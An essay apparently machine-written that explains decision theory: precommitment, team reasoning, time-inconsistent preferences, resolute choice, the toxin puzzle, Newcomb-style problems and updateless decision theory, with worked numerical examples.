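# Precommitment and Team Formation as Routes to a Single Decision-Maker

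## What makes several choices the work of one agent?

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. An agent in this sense is anything that can deliberate and act, usually an individual person. The theory takes the agent as given and assumes that it ranks a set of options and picks one. Many decisions do not fit this description, because several people may run a firm or steer a ship together, and even one person chooses at many moments, with different temptations and memories at each.

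Two processes can turn such a collection of choosers into something that decision theory can treat as one agent. In *precommitment*, a person binds their later selves to a plan by removing some of their later options or attaching penalties to them. *Team formation* gives several choosers one shared objective. Comparing the two requires some tools from decision theory and game theory, and a clear idea of what "one agent" might mean.

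### Tables, trees and policies

In a decision table the rows are the agent's options, the columns are states of the world outside the agent's control, and each entry is the outcome of one option in one state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates it with a walk:

| | No rain | Rain |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the umbrella | very comfortable stroll | miserable wet stroll |
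| Take the umbrella | comfortable stroll | comfortable stroll |

To choose between the rows, the walker needs to know how good the outcomes are and how likely the states. Utility is a number for how much the agent wants an outcome. The expected utility of an option is the average of its utilities, weighted by the probabilities of the states:

$$EU(a) = \sum_s P(s)\,u(a,s)$$

Suppose the very comfortable stroll has utility 10, the comfortable one 8 and the wet one 0, and the walker puts the probability of rain at 0.3. Leaving the umbrella then has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7 and taking it has 8, so the walker takes it. Adding a constant to all the utilities, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, would not change any choice, so we cannot use the numbers to compare one person's utilities with another's.

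A decision tree also shows the order of events. Its nodes are choice points or chance events, and its branches are the options. As Ulysses approaches the island of the Sirens, he can have his crew tie him to the mast and reach home with some humiliation, or he can sail free. If he sails free, he must choose again once he hears the song, either staying on the island for good or sailing home.

A chooser does not always know which point of the tree they have reached. An *information set* is a group of decision points that the chooser cannot tell apart. For example, a card player who must bet without seeing the opponent's hand could be facing any of many deals, all of which lie in one information set. Osborne (2005) explains in *Strategic and extensive games* that the options must be the same at every point in the set, because otherwise the chooser could use them to tell the points apart.

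A *policy*, which game theorists call a "strategy", is a rule that fixes what the chooser does at every information set. "Take the umbrella if the forecast is for rain, and leave it if the forecast is dry" is a policy. With two forecasts and two options after each, the walker has four possible policies. A policy also specifies what to do in situations that it will never lead to. "Get tied up, but sail home if I ever find myself free" and "get tied up, but stay with the Sirens if I ever find myself free" are different policies, though they produce the same voyage.

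Judging a policy *ex ante* means judging it from a point before the first choice and before any information arrives. The walker who decides the night before, with no forecast yet, on a rule for when to carry an umbrella is choosing ex ante.

Any decision tree can be turned into a table by making each policy a row, but this assumes that whoever chooses a policy also controls the later choices in it. Ulysses' best row is "sail free, then go home", which gets him to Ithaca without the humiliation of being tied to the mast. But he predicts that he will stay once he hears the song. Decision theorists call him naive if he treats that row as available anyway, and sophisticated if he first works out what he will do later and crosses the row out. His best remaining option is then to be tied to the mast. So we can't write down Ulysses' table without deciding whether, when he plans the voyage, he controls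 what he will do after hearing the song.

### One table, two readings

A small example can illustrate the rest of the subject. Someone has to make two choices, each either High or Low. Choosing High both times yields 2, choosing Low both times yields 1, and a mismatch yields 0.

| | Second choice: High | Second choice: Low |
|---|---|---|
| **First choice: High** | 2 | 0 |
| **First choice: Low** | 0 | 1 |

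In the first reading, the table is a game for two people, Ana and Ben, who are in separate rooms and cannot talk. Ana picks the row, Ben picks the column, and each receives the number in the cell. Gold and Sugden (2007), in *Theories of Team Agency*, call this kind of game Hi-Lo. If Ana thinks Ben will choose High with probability *q*, then High is worth 2*q* to her and Low is worth 1 − *q*, so High is the better choice when *q* is above one third. The same reasoning applies to Ben.

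Both High is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing only their own choice. Both Low is also an equilibrium, since a player who switches to High alone gets 0 instead of 1. Osborne, who uses the same payoffs, finds a third equilibrium, in which each player picks High with probability one third. Its average payoff is 2/3, which is worse than both choosing Low. Ana's best choice depends on what she expects Ben to do, and his depends on what he expects her to do, so this reasoning alone cannot single out High.

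The table can also describe one person who chooses on Monday and again on Tuesday, when she remembers that she made a choice but not which. *Modeling Bounded Rationality* (Rubinstein 1998) gives the example of a user who picks one of two passwords, must repeat it later, and has some reason to prefer one of them. In the tree, Tuesday has two decision points, one after High and one after Low, which form a single information set. Monday also has one information set, so there are four policies, one for each cell of the table, with payoffs of 2, 0, 0 and 1. Judged ex ante, High on both days is best, and she can work this out without guessing what anybody will do.

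This assumes that she can pick a cell. Suppose we instead treat her as two *time-slices*, a separate chooser at each moment. Monday's slice picks only the row and Tuesday's only the column, so the problem from the two rooms returns. If Monday's slice takes it as fixed that Tuesday's will choose Low, her best choice is also Low. Memory would remove the problem, because Tuesday's slice would match whatever Monday's had done. Monday's slice would know this and choose High. Without memory, Tuesday's slice knows no more about Monday's choice than Ben knows about Ana's.

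Rubinstein thinks it ridiculous to end up with no way to distinguish the good policy from the bad one. On this view, a single player regards its own present and future actions as under its control and takes only other players' actions as given. But Rubinstein also accepts that some people cannot control what they will do later, and that their situation is then a game among several players. In *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall*, Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018) work with choosers who control only their immediate action. They concede that this approach does not rule out an outcome in the password game that one might call unrealistic, and find it a better fit for an organisation whose members want the same thing but cannot coordinate.

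Game theorists model a forgetful decision-maker as a team, and vice versa. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, credit the mathematician John Isbell with reading such a decision-maker as an organisation whose agents share the same interests, act on different occasions, and receive instructions that together amount to a policy. *Simplifying imperfect recall games* (2025) treats two teammates who independently choose a side of a coin as one player, and *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) likewise phrases team games as problems for one forgetful agent. The payoffs are the same either way, so they don't determine whether one agent or several are choosing.

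### Three tests of unity

The phrase "a single decision-maker" may refer to coverage, ranking or execution, and talk of "I" or "we" tends to blur these distinctions.

*Coverage* means that one policy determines all the choices. Its options are whole combinations of choices, which are the cells of the table, and not just the rows or the columns. Ana and Ben want the same outcome and know the same facts, but they lack coverage because neither of them can choose "both High".

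*Ranking* means that one objective and one set of beliefs put the policies in order. A shared objective is not enough without shared beliefs. Suppose two walkers share an umbrella and agree that leaving it at home has a utility of 10 if it stays dry and 0 if it rains, while taking it has a utility of 8 either way. If *p* is the probability of rain, leaving it has an expected utility of 10 × (1 − *p*), which exceeds 8 only if *p* is below 0.2. A walker who puts the probability at 0.1 therefore wants to leave the umbrella, while one who puts it at 0.6 wants to take it. Members of a team may still learn different things as events unfold, but the test requires that they would rank the policies the same way ex ante.

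A group can meet every other condition for being one agent and still lack a shared ranking of policies. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two suspects each decide whether to stay quiet or inform on the other. With Osborne's payoffs, each gets 2 if both stay quiet and 1 if both inform; if only one informs, he gets 3 and the other gets 0. Suppose they hand both decisions to a lawyer, with binding orders to keep them both quiet. The lawyer then carries out one policy that covers both choices. But each suspect would still rank highest the policy under which he informs and the other stays quiet, so their arrangement is a treaty between two agents.

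*Execution* means that each part carries out its share. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes a woman who wants a decent retirement and plans to save for it, but each time she could save, she prefers to spend the money on one more small indulgence. Her plan covers every payday, and she ranks it above the alternatives when she looks ahead, yet she never saves anything. Execution fails here because her ranking reverses as the indulgence comes close. It can also fail without a change of mind, as when a loyal employee misreads an instruction.

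The difficulty of the execution test depends on what happens at an information set. Piccione and Rubinstein distinguish a point of decision from a point where the chooser merely executes a policy. If the person only executes the plan on Tuesday, then choosing High on both Monday and Tuesday follows from the plan. If Tuesday is a point of decision, the person can reconsider, and something must keep the plan in force.

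### Two routes to one agent

Precommitment helps ensure that a plan is carried out by limiting later choices. It can do this through incentives. For example, the would-be saver can join a scheme that pays part of her salary into a retirement fund, penalizes withdrawals and requires a month's notice to leave. Precommitment can also remove the option to deviate, as the ropes do for Ulysses.

Both methods work on the High/Low table. Suppose the person settles on High for both days but fears that she will press Low on Tuesday. If she can disable Tuesday's Low button in advance, the right-hand column disappears, and Monday's choice is between 2 and 0. Or she can arrange a fine of *c* for pressing Low on Tuesday, which changes the right-hand column from 0 and 1 to −*c* and 1 − *c*. Tuesday's slice does not know which row she is in, so the fine is certain to work only if High beats Low in both rows.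 High already beats Low in the top row, and it does so in the bottom row if 0 is greater than 1 − *c*. Any fine above 1 is therefore enough, and she never has to pay it.

Being tied up humiliates Ulysses. Some philosophers therefore hold that he chooses well at the outset but is not fully rational over the whole voyage, since sailing unbound and then going home would have been better. The ropes also don't change how he later ranks his options. He tells his companions beforehand to resist when he tries to get loose, because he expects to disagree with his earlier choice by then.

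Precommitment requires power over the later choice. Monday's slice can disable Tuesday's button, but Ana cannot disable a button in Ben's room. She could disable her own Low button, but that gives Ben no more reason to choose High unless he learns of it.

Team formation gives Ana and Ben the joint set of options they lack and a common objective for ranking those options. Gold and Sugden describe this as a change from asking "What should I do?" to asking "What should we do?". The *unit of agency* is the time-slice, person or group for which one asks the question. In their terms, a person identifies with a group when she thinks of it as a single entity pursuing a single objective. If Ana and Ben each identify with the pair, and each knows that the other does, they have four joint options, worth 2, 0, 0 and 1. The best is for both to choose High, so each chooses High. The same account covers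 an individual who reasons only for herself, by treating her as a team of one.

Nobody has disabled a button here, so the members must carry out the plan themselves. This is easy in High/Low, because anyone who expects the other to choose High would lose 2 by choosing Low. It is harder for the two suspects. Suppose they form a team that aims to maximize the sum of their payoffs. The team gets 4 if both stay quiet, 3 if one informs and 2 if both inform, so its best policy is for both to stay quiet. But a suspect who goes back to considering only his own payoff can still raise it from 2 to 3 by informing if the other stays quiet.

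## How does committing to a plan unite a person's successive selves?

A plan is *dynamically inconsistent* if the person who adopts it will later prefer to abandon it, even though nothing has happened that she did not foresee. Suppose someone resolves every evening to get up at six, and every morning prefers to stay in bed. Unlike someone who calls off a picnic because of rain, she has learned nothing new. She can commit to her plan by putting her alarm clock out of reach, so that her morning self has to get up to turn it off, or by simply deciding to get up and relying on her morning self to act on that decision.

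### A person as a series of choosers

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, modelled a consumer who spreads a fixed stock of goods over her life and may reconsider the plan at any date. At date τ she prefers the plan that maximizes

$$\Phi_\tau = \int_0^T \lambda(t-\tau)\,u[C(t),t]\,dt$$

Here *C*(*t*) is what she consumes at time *t*, and *u* is the utility she gets from it at that moment. The discount function λ gives the weight she now attaches to utility at a distance of *t* − τ from the present. Strotz separates this distance from the calendar date. If I look forward to champagne on 26 September because it is my birthday, the date matters as much to me in January as in August. But the champagne's weight changes while I wait if I care more about it as it gets closer.

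Strotz proved that a person who keeps reconsidering will stick to her original plan only if her discount function is λ(*t*) = *k*^*t* for some constant *k*, meaning that she discounts the future at a constant rate. To divide goods between 1957 and 1958, she needs to know only how much weight she gives one year relative to the other. With a constant rate, this relative weight is the same whether she decides in 1956 or in 1957, but with any other discount function it changes as the years approach, and so does her preferred division. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports psychological experiments which suggest that humans and other animals often discount inconsistently. They prefer a larger, later reward while both rewards are far off, then switch to the smaller, earlier one when it is near.

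Strotz describes a person over time as "an infinity of individuals", each applying the same discount function from a later date. He compares them to a family of brothers in which the oldest controls the income from an estate until he dies, a year later, and the next takes over. Every brother cares about the whole family, but each weighs its members differently. The current head can set up a trust that his successors cannot revoke, or he can spend heavily on his favourites now because he knows his successors will favour them less.

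### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

Suppose a person gives full weight to a reward she can have at once and half weight to any later reward, however long the delay. She can take 6 at time 1 or wait and receive 10 at time 2. At time 0 both rewards lie in the future, so they are worth 3 and 5 to her, and she prefers to wait. At time 1 the early reward is worth its full 6 and the later one is still worth 5, so she prefers to take the 6. Her preference reverses because the early reward's weight doubles once she can have it at once, and the later reward is less than twice as large.

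A *naive* chooser plans at time 0 to wait and then takes the 6. A *sophisticated* chooser predicts that she would do the same, so without outside help she plans to take the 6 and does. If someone offers her a device that removes the early option, she compares a reward worth 5 with one worth 3 and will give up as much as 2, in time-0 value, for the device. A *resolute* chooser plans to wait and then waits, because that was the plan.

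| Chooser | Plan at time 0 | What happens at time 1 | Value judged at time 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | wait | takes the 6 | expects 5, gets 3 |
| Sophisticated, no device | take the 6 | takes the 6 | 3 |
| Sophisticated, device at price *p* | buy the device and wait | has to wait | 5 − *p* |
| Resolute | wait | waits by choice | 5 |

The naive chooser would not pay for the device, since she expects to keep to her plan without it. At time 0 nobody could tell her from the resolute chooser, because both sincerely plan to wait. This matters more when a failed plan is dangerous. Lotito, in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*, discusses an example by the economist Peter Hammond, in which someone would most like to take an addictive drug for a while and then stop, but will prefer to go on once addicted. A sophisticated chooser never starts, a resolute one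 starts and stops on schedule, and one who overestimates his resolve ends up an addict.

Strotz calls the purchase of such devices the strategy of precommitment. He cites Christmas savings clubs with poor returns and his own choice to have a nine-month salary paid over twelve. He thinks the puzzle is why people do not precommit more often, and his explanation is that they are unsure of their future tastes and opportunities, so they will also pay to keep options open. In the example, suppose there is a chance *r* that the 10 never arrives. Being bound to wait is then worth 5(1 − *r*) at time 0, against 3 for staying free, so the device is worth 2 − 5*r*, and nothing once *r* reaches 0.4.

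### Ropes and resolve

Precommitment by outside constraint does not need the later self's agreement, because the earlier self arranges matters so that the later self's judgment makes no difference. In the philosopher Jon Elster's standard case, Ulysses has himself tied up so that his later self cannot act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a stranger method, which the philosopher Derek Parfit based on the economist Thomas Schelling's idea that being obviously rational is not always an advantage in a conflict. A robber threatens to shoot a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man swallows a drug that makes him irrational for a short time, and starts begging the robber to kill the children he loves. Because the drug has left the man unable to respond to threats, the robber's best move is to flee before the police come.

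Precommitment gives the earlier self control over the later one without giving them a common view. Judged by her preferences at time 1, the person with the commitment device gets 5 when she could have had 6. Strotz's examples include people who use this control selfishly. Someone who borrows for a present pleasure also precommits, because his later selves must repay the debt, and they may well regret it.

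The time-0 self still has some merit as a guardian, because she gives times 1 and 2 the same weight and so judges impartially between them, while the self at time 1 favours her own moment. Strotz likewise trusts people to divide their resources among future dates, as long as none of those dates is close. But the guardian and her ward remain two parties, because the device meets only two of the three tests of unity, coverage and execution, and leaves the two selves with different rankings.

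Resolve requires the later self to take part. In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), the philosopher Edward McClennen develops the idea of resolute choice, in which an agent treats her initial evaluation as settling what she does later. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II* finds two ideas in this account. The earlier self is a controlling self, and the later self is not completely independent of it. The later self also has an incentive to go along. Both ideas are needed, because without an incentive the later self would be like Ulysses without the ropes, with nothing to hold him to the plan.

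For McClennen, the incentive is a gain that every time-slice shares. *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* (2017) illustrates this with someone who wants to watch one episode of a television series during a coffee break. After one episode she will prefer to watch a second, and her work will suffer. If she is sophisticated, she foresees this and watches nothing. Yet at every moment, even when she is tempted, she prefers one episode to none. Resolving to stop after one therefore leaves every time-slice better off than precommitting by watching nothing.

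Whether the example with 6 and 10 passes this test depends on what the person would have done without resolve. If no device is available, a sophisticated chooser takes the 6, which the self at time 1 prefers to waiting. A resolution to wait would make that self worse off, so McClennen's argument gives her no reason to keep it. If a device is for sale at a price of 1, a sophisticated chooser buys it. Resolve then achieves the same wait without the fee, and no time-slice is worse off than with the device. But even when every time-slice gains from the arrangement as a whole, the self at time 1 could gain still more by taking the 6, because no device prevents it.

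### Why violations of expected utility call for a plan

The same trouble can arise even when a person's preferences don't change over time, if those preferences violate the *independence axiom* of expected utility theory. If you prefer lottery A to lottery B, the axiom requires you also to prefer a chance *p* of playing A to the same chance of playing B, when the remaining probability 1 − *p* leads to the same prize either way.

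Lotito discusses an example that McClennen adapted from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. A woman prefers $2,400 for certain to a gamble that pays $2,500 with probability 33/34 and otherwise nothing. She also prefers a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400, perhaps because certainty is no longer on offer and the two chances look alike. No assignment of utilities can produce both preferences. According to the first,

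$$u(2400) > \tfrac{33}{34}\,u(2500) + \tfrac{1}{34}\,u(0)$$

Multiplying both sides by 0.34 and adding 0.66 *u*(0) gives

$$0.34\,u(2400) + 0.66\,u(0) > 0.33\,u(2500) + 0.67\,u(0)$$

which is the reverse of the second.

Suppose the choice is spread over time. A draw first gives her a 34% chance of getting to choose between the sure $2,400 and the gamble, and a 66% chance of getting nothing. Before the draw, planning to gamble gives her a 33% chance of $2,500, and planning to take the sure money gives her a 34% chance of $2,400, so she plans to gamble. But if she gets through the draw, she faces the original choice and prefers the sure money. Her plan is dynamically inconsistent even though her preferences between lotteries have not changed.

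This can cost her money. Suppose she could have skipped the draw at the start by accepting another lottery, with a 34% chance of $2,401 and a 66% chance of $1. She likes it slightly less than the plan to gamble. If she is naive, she turns it down, enters the draw, and takes the sure money if she gets the chance. She ends up with a 34% chance of $2,400 and otherwise nothing, a dollar less in either case than the lottery she turned down. A sophisticated chooser foresees that she would take the sure money, so she accepts the other lottery. A resolute chooser enters the draw and gambles as planned, the prospect she liked best.

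Hammond treats such troubles as an argument for expected utility. His principle of *consequentialism* says that we should value acts only by their consequences. He shows that this principle and a consistency condition together imply both the independence axiom and the requirement that preferences form an ordering. An agent who violates either one can therefore face a decision tree in which her later self will not do what she now wants.

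The economist Mark Machina replied that the argument relies on the assumption that, after the draw, she ignores the risk she has just run and treats the rest of the tree as a new problem. Machina thinks someone with her preferences would instead regard that risk as "consumed". She has lived through a 66% chance of getting nothing, and it still affects how she values the remaining options. So after the draw she goes on comparing a 33% chance of $2,500 with a 34% chance of $2,400, and she gambles as planned.

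Verbeek, in *Justifying Rational Choice*, sets out the three conditions McClennen uses to identify what each kind of chooser gives up. *Dynamic consistency* requires that an acceptable plan remain acceptable as the person carries it out. *Normal-form/extensive-form coincidence* requires that she aim for the same outcome whether she settles everything in one choice or in several. *Separability* requires that she choose at each point as though the rest of the decision tree were a new problem. The naive chooser gives up dynamic consistency. The sophisticated chooser gives up coincidence, since she would pick the gamble if she could settle the matter in a single choice. Resolute choosers and Machina's agents give up separability. Someone with stable preferences that satisfy expected utility theory meets all three conditions, so she can choose afresh at every point and still carry out her original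 plan.

A person who violates independence and wants the prospect she ranks highest therefore needs a plan that she will keep. She also has a better claim than the impatient person to be one agent over time, because on Machina's account she has one ranking of whole policies, which she holds before and after the draw. Choosing a whole policy before information arrives can be useful for other reasons too, but here it follows from what she cares about. To act on this ranking, she has to let something that might have happened, and did not, influence her present choice. The impatient person has no single ranking, because at time 1 she prefers the 6 even when she considers the whole plan from the start.

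### The toxin puzzle

In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Kavka (1983) devised a test of resolve alone. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if at midnight tonight you intend to drink a vial of toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin will make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner will check your intention, and if you pass, the money will be in your account hours before you are due to drink. You may then change your mind. The contract rules out precommitment devices, so you cannot arrange outside incentives, hire a hypnotist or make yourself forget the facts.

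In Kavka's toxin puzzle, you will receive a million dollars if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin the next afternoon that would make you ill for a day. The money would be worth the illness, yet you seem unable to earn it. By the afternoon you will either have the money or not, and drinking will only make you ill. If you can see at midnight that you will have no reason to drink, you cannot intend to. Kavka concludes that our reasons for acting limit what we can intend, much as evidence limits what we can believe.

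The philosopher David Gauthier thinks the reasoning goes wrong earlier. His *Assure and Threaten* (1994) starts with two farmers, an example adapted from David Hume. My crops will be ready next week and yours a week later, and we would both do better by harvesting together. You will help me only if I sincerely assure you that I will help you in return. But I am about to retire to Florida, so once you have helped me, helping you would take work and gain me nothing. If at each moment I do whatever is best for me from then on, I know that I will not help you. I therefore cannot sincerely say that I will, and we each harvest alone.

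Gauthier's solution is to compare only courses of action that I can choose as wholes. Giving a sincere assurance and then breaking it would be best for me, but I cannot choose to do both, because a sincere assurance includes the intention to keep it. The best course that I can choose is to give the assurance and then help, so I have reason to help when the time comes. One might object that this reason rightly outweighs my convenience when I give the assurance, but not later. Gauthier answers that if I can foresee this shift, I cannot give a sincere assurance in the first place. By the same reasoning, he and McClennen hold that someone who did well to adopt the plan of drinking the toxin should drink it.

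Gauthier does not think a person must keep every plan. His condition, quoted in Mintoff's *How can intentions make actions rational* (2022), is that I must expect my life to go better by keeping a commitment than if I had made no commitment at all. The toxin plan passes, because a million dollars and a day of illness are better than neither. A threat that has failed to deter anyone will often fail the test. If carrying it out would leave me worse off than never having made it, I should not carry it out. Gauthier also allows a person to change her mind when the situation is not what she reasonably expected, whereas ropes like Ulysses' would hold her either way.

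Many philosophers remain unconvinced. Levy, in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, denies that an act is rational just because the intention to do it was. Parfit, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' account of *Practical Rationality and Preference*, uses examples to argue that it can be irrational to act on a disposition that it was rational to acquire. The man with the robber in his house fits this description, since he was wise to take the drug but still acted madly under its influence. Verbeek adds David Velleman's objection to the idea that a method of choice is rational if it succeeds. If we pick a method because it succeeds, we are already using some method to make that pick, and its rationality is what we wanted to establish.

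These objections do not affect Gauthier's point that a person benefits from treating midnight and the following afternoon as parts of one policy. Such a person can get the million, whereas someone who reconsiders from scratch at every moment cannot. The objections concern whether this benefit is any reason to drink the toxin in the afternoon, when the money is already in the bank.

### Does an old plan give a present reason?

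The philosopher Brian Hedden would deny that a person's earlier plan has special authority over her later self. He defends *time-slice rationality* in his book *Reasons without Persons*. Lenman's *Reasons without Humans* identifies its two theses as Synchronicity, on which every requirement of rationality concerns a single time, and Impartiality, on which a person's own attitudes at other times have no special standing. On this view, for purposes of rational evaluation, a person's earlier self is related to her much as another person is. Suppose that at time 1 the impatient chooser finds a note in her own handwriting telling her to wait for the reward of 10. The note may be good evidence that waiting is wise, as a friend's note might be, but on Hedden's view her having written it gives it no further authority.

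Strotz made a similar point in 1955, when he wrote that following a plan merely because it used to be optimal is not rational. *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* uses this point against both defences of resolve. Gauthier says we should follow the best procedure for deliberating, but which procedure is best changes when our preferences do. At time 1, the best procedure is to resist temptation always except today. Gauthier correctly points out that even a tempted person usually wants to resist similar temptations in future, and so does better with a procedure of always resisting than with one of always giving in. But a procedure with a single exception would suit her better still.

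McClennen's appeal to cooperation among time-slices faces a different difficulty. If the slices are separate agents, the later one never made the resolution. She is like a farmer who returns from a break to find that his neighbour, unasked, has harvested the rest of his field in the hope of getting help later. It might be kind to return the favour, but he gave no assurance that he would. If the slices are stages of one agent, that agent has simply changed her mind, and there is no other party to hold her to the agreement. Cooperation requires slices unified enough to share a resolution but separate enough for the earlier one's preferences still to count. This difficulty leaves open whether a person could instead form a team with her other selves.

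Michael Bratman, a philosopher of action, defends sticking to plans without claiming that past decisions have authority over the present. On his view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, a planner should consider how she will see things when the plan is complete, and should normally avoid changes that she will then regret. The person who takes the 6 can expect to wish at time 2 that she had waited, and she can take account of this future regret at time 1. This argument works only if she has reason to care what she will think later. Bratman believes that creatures who depend on planning do have such a reason, and has since suggested that they may be under rational pressure to change their present preferences to fit the plan. A strict defender of time-slice rationality can accept that the person will regret taking the 6 but deny that this rationally requires her to wait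 if she does not mind the prospect of regret.

Plans also help people complete long projects, a more ordinary use that is harder to do without. The review of *Reasons without Persons* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews mentions the goal of finishing a degree, which requires a student to choose a subject and stay with it long enough to complete the courses. *Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017) argues that rationality includes at least one norm that extends over time, a norm to fill in the details of partial plans. A student who has decided to take a degree but never chooses a subject seems to be going wrong, even if there was no particular moment when she had to choose. The article also explores how to explain this with norms for single moments, so it does not settle the matter against Hedden.

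*Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* suggests that a tempted person's preferences often do not express what she really wants. If she wanted to finish her work all along and the television merely clouded her judgment, then stopping after one episode is rational by her own stable standard, with or without a resolution. In that case she was a single agent from the beginning, and the plan only helped her act as one. If her underlying desires changed instead, the arguments for resolve still fail.

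The same work finds an exception where a person's desires leave open which of several rankings she should have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes such a case, from the philosopher John Broome. God tells Abraham to sacrifice his son Isaac on a mountain. Suppose that obeying God and saving Isaac are so different in kind that neither is better and they are not equally good. Abraham may then reasonably set out, and just as reasonably turn back at the foot of the mountain. But by then he has damaged his son's trust, and he would have done better to refuse at home. He would have avoided this result if he had chosen either course and kept to it. The plan would have settled a question that his values left open, and keeping it would never have required him to act against a preference.

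## When is it better to choose one policy for every situation in advance?

A person with stable tastes who satisfies expected utility theory can usually do without a plan. Suppose she will see a signal *x*, such as a weather forecast, and then act. If π is her policy and π(*x*) is the action it assigns to *x*, the expected utility of the policy is

$$EU(\pi)=\sum_x P(x)\,u(x,\pi(x))$$

Each signal contributes one term to the sum, and only her action after that signal affects its size. She can therefore wait for the forecast, then pick the best action, and do as well as if she had chosen the best policy in advance.

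Choosing the best action for each signal separately may not produce the best policy if what happens after one signal depends on what the agent would have done after another, usually because somebody can predict her. The utility in each term is then *u*(*x*, π), a function of the whole policy.

### Choices that others predict

In Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, you may take a large box alone or both it and a small box. The small box holds $1,000. A very reliable predictor has put $1 million in the large box if she expected you to take it alone, and nothing if she expected you to take both.

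*Causal decision theory* ranks acts by how good their effects are likely to be. *Evidential decision theory* ranks them by how good an outcome you would expect if you learned that you had performed them. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, someone who takes only the large box can expect 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and someone who takes both can expect 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. An evidential agent therefore takes only the large box, while a causal agent takes both because the large box is already full or empty and the small one adds $1,000 either way.

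A causal agent who could bind herself before the prediction would bind herself to take one box, since her commitment would cause the million to be in it. But as Meacham (2010) points out in *Binding and Its Consequences*, no commitment of hers can affect the box's contents if the predictor acted before she was born.

The two theories give different answers in Newcomb's problem, but both fail in *counterfactual mugging*. A predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, she asks you for $100. If it lands heads, she gives you $10,000, but only if she predicted that you would have paid on tails.

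| Policy | Tails | Heads | Value ex ante |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | −$100 | $10,000 | $4,950 |
| Refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The coin lands tails and she asks for the money. Paying now costs you $100 and neither causes nor indicates any gain, so causal and evidential agents both refuse. Yet before the toss either would have committed to paying, given the chance. (The causal agent would have to do it before the predictor studied her, or the commitment could not influence the prediction.)

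Paying can be the better policy even if the predictor is imperfect. If she is right about any policy with probability *q*, the expected value in advance is 5,000*q* − 50 for paying and 5,000(1 − *q*) for refusing, so paying is better whenever *q* is above 0.505.

Unlike the impatient person, whose ranking of whole plans changes, someone who has seen the coin land tails can still agree that paying was the better policy as judged before the coin was tossed. She only doubts that this judgment should guide her now that she knows the result.

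Information can also harm an agent when nobody is rewarding her for being disposed to act a certain way. Meacham discusses an example by the philosopher Frank Arntzenius in which the Yankees play ten games against the Red Sox and have a 90% chance of winning each. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells you whether you will win it. A winning bet wins more on the Red Sox and a losing bet loses less, so an evidential agent backs the Red Sox every time and can expect to lose $7 over the series. A causal agent ignores the predictor, backs the Yankees and can expect to win $7. An evidential agent who could bind herself before hearing the predictor would back the Yankees too.

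### Updateless decision theory

Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) proposed a rule under which an agent pays the mugger without having made any commitment. Dai asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, which takes all the AI's memories and observations as input and returns an output. The same algorithm may also run elsewhere, such as in a predictor's model of the AI, where it returns the same output for the same input.

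Dai's agent considers how the whole world would go if its algorithm returned each possible output for the input it has received, and it still counts the possibilities that its observations have ruled out. In counterfactual mugging, returning "pay" for the input "tails" costs $100 if the coin lands tails and earns $10,000 if it lands heads, because the predictor's payment depends on that same output. Each case keeps its original weight of one half, so the agent pays.

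The approach became known as *updateless decision theory*, because the agent evaluates its options with its *prior*, the probabilities it assigned before making any observations. It can still act on what it observes. In another of Dai's examples, an urn holds five red and five white balls, and the agent must state the probability of red before each draw, scoring higher for better predictions. The policy with the best average score is to state the proportion of red among the remaining balls, so after drawing one red ball the agent answers 4/9, as it would by updating. The order of the balls doesn't depend on what the agent would have answered after other draws, so here choosing a policy in advance gives the same answers as deciding after each draw.

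Dai's original agent chose an output only for the input it had actually received. In 2010 Dai found that this was not enough. Suppose someone copies you, gives one copy the number 1 and the other the number 2, and asks each to choose A or B without talking to the other. Each copy gets $10 if their choices differ and nothing if they match.

| Policy | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Each receives |
|---|---|---|---|
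| Always A | A | A | $0 |
| Always B | B | B | $0 |
| A if 1, B if 2 | A | B | $10 |
| B if 1, A if 2 | B | A | $10 |

Copy 1 has to work out what choosing A would imply about copy 2's choice. If it implies that copy 2 also chooses A, then by symmetry choosing B implies that copy 2 chooses B, and neither option earns anything. If it implies that copy 2 chooses B, then by symmetry choosing B implies that copy 2 chooses A, and both options look equally good. Either way, the options tie, so copy 1 might as well choose A. But copy 2 reasons the same way and also chooses A, so they get nothing.

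Dai's solution was to choose the whole policy before looking at the number. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the revised rule as

$$EU(f)=\sum_{E} M(f,E)\,U(E)$$

Here *f* is a policy, *E* is a way the world might unfold, *M*(*f*, *E*) is the probability of *E* if the agent follows *f*, and *U*(*E*) is the utility of *E*. The agent finds the policy *f*\* with the highest value and, on receiving input *X*, returns *f*\*(*X*). Both copies compare the same four policies and break the tie between the last two the same way, for example by taking the one listed first. Copy 1 then chooses A and copy 2 chooses B.

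Under the original rule, copy 1 would also succeed if it had the right beliefs about copy 2, but whoever supplied those beliefs would already have had to decide which copy should choose A. Under the revised rule, the agent makes that decision itself. The copies achieve coverage because each considers whole combinations of choices.

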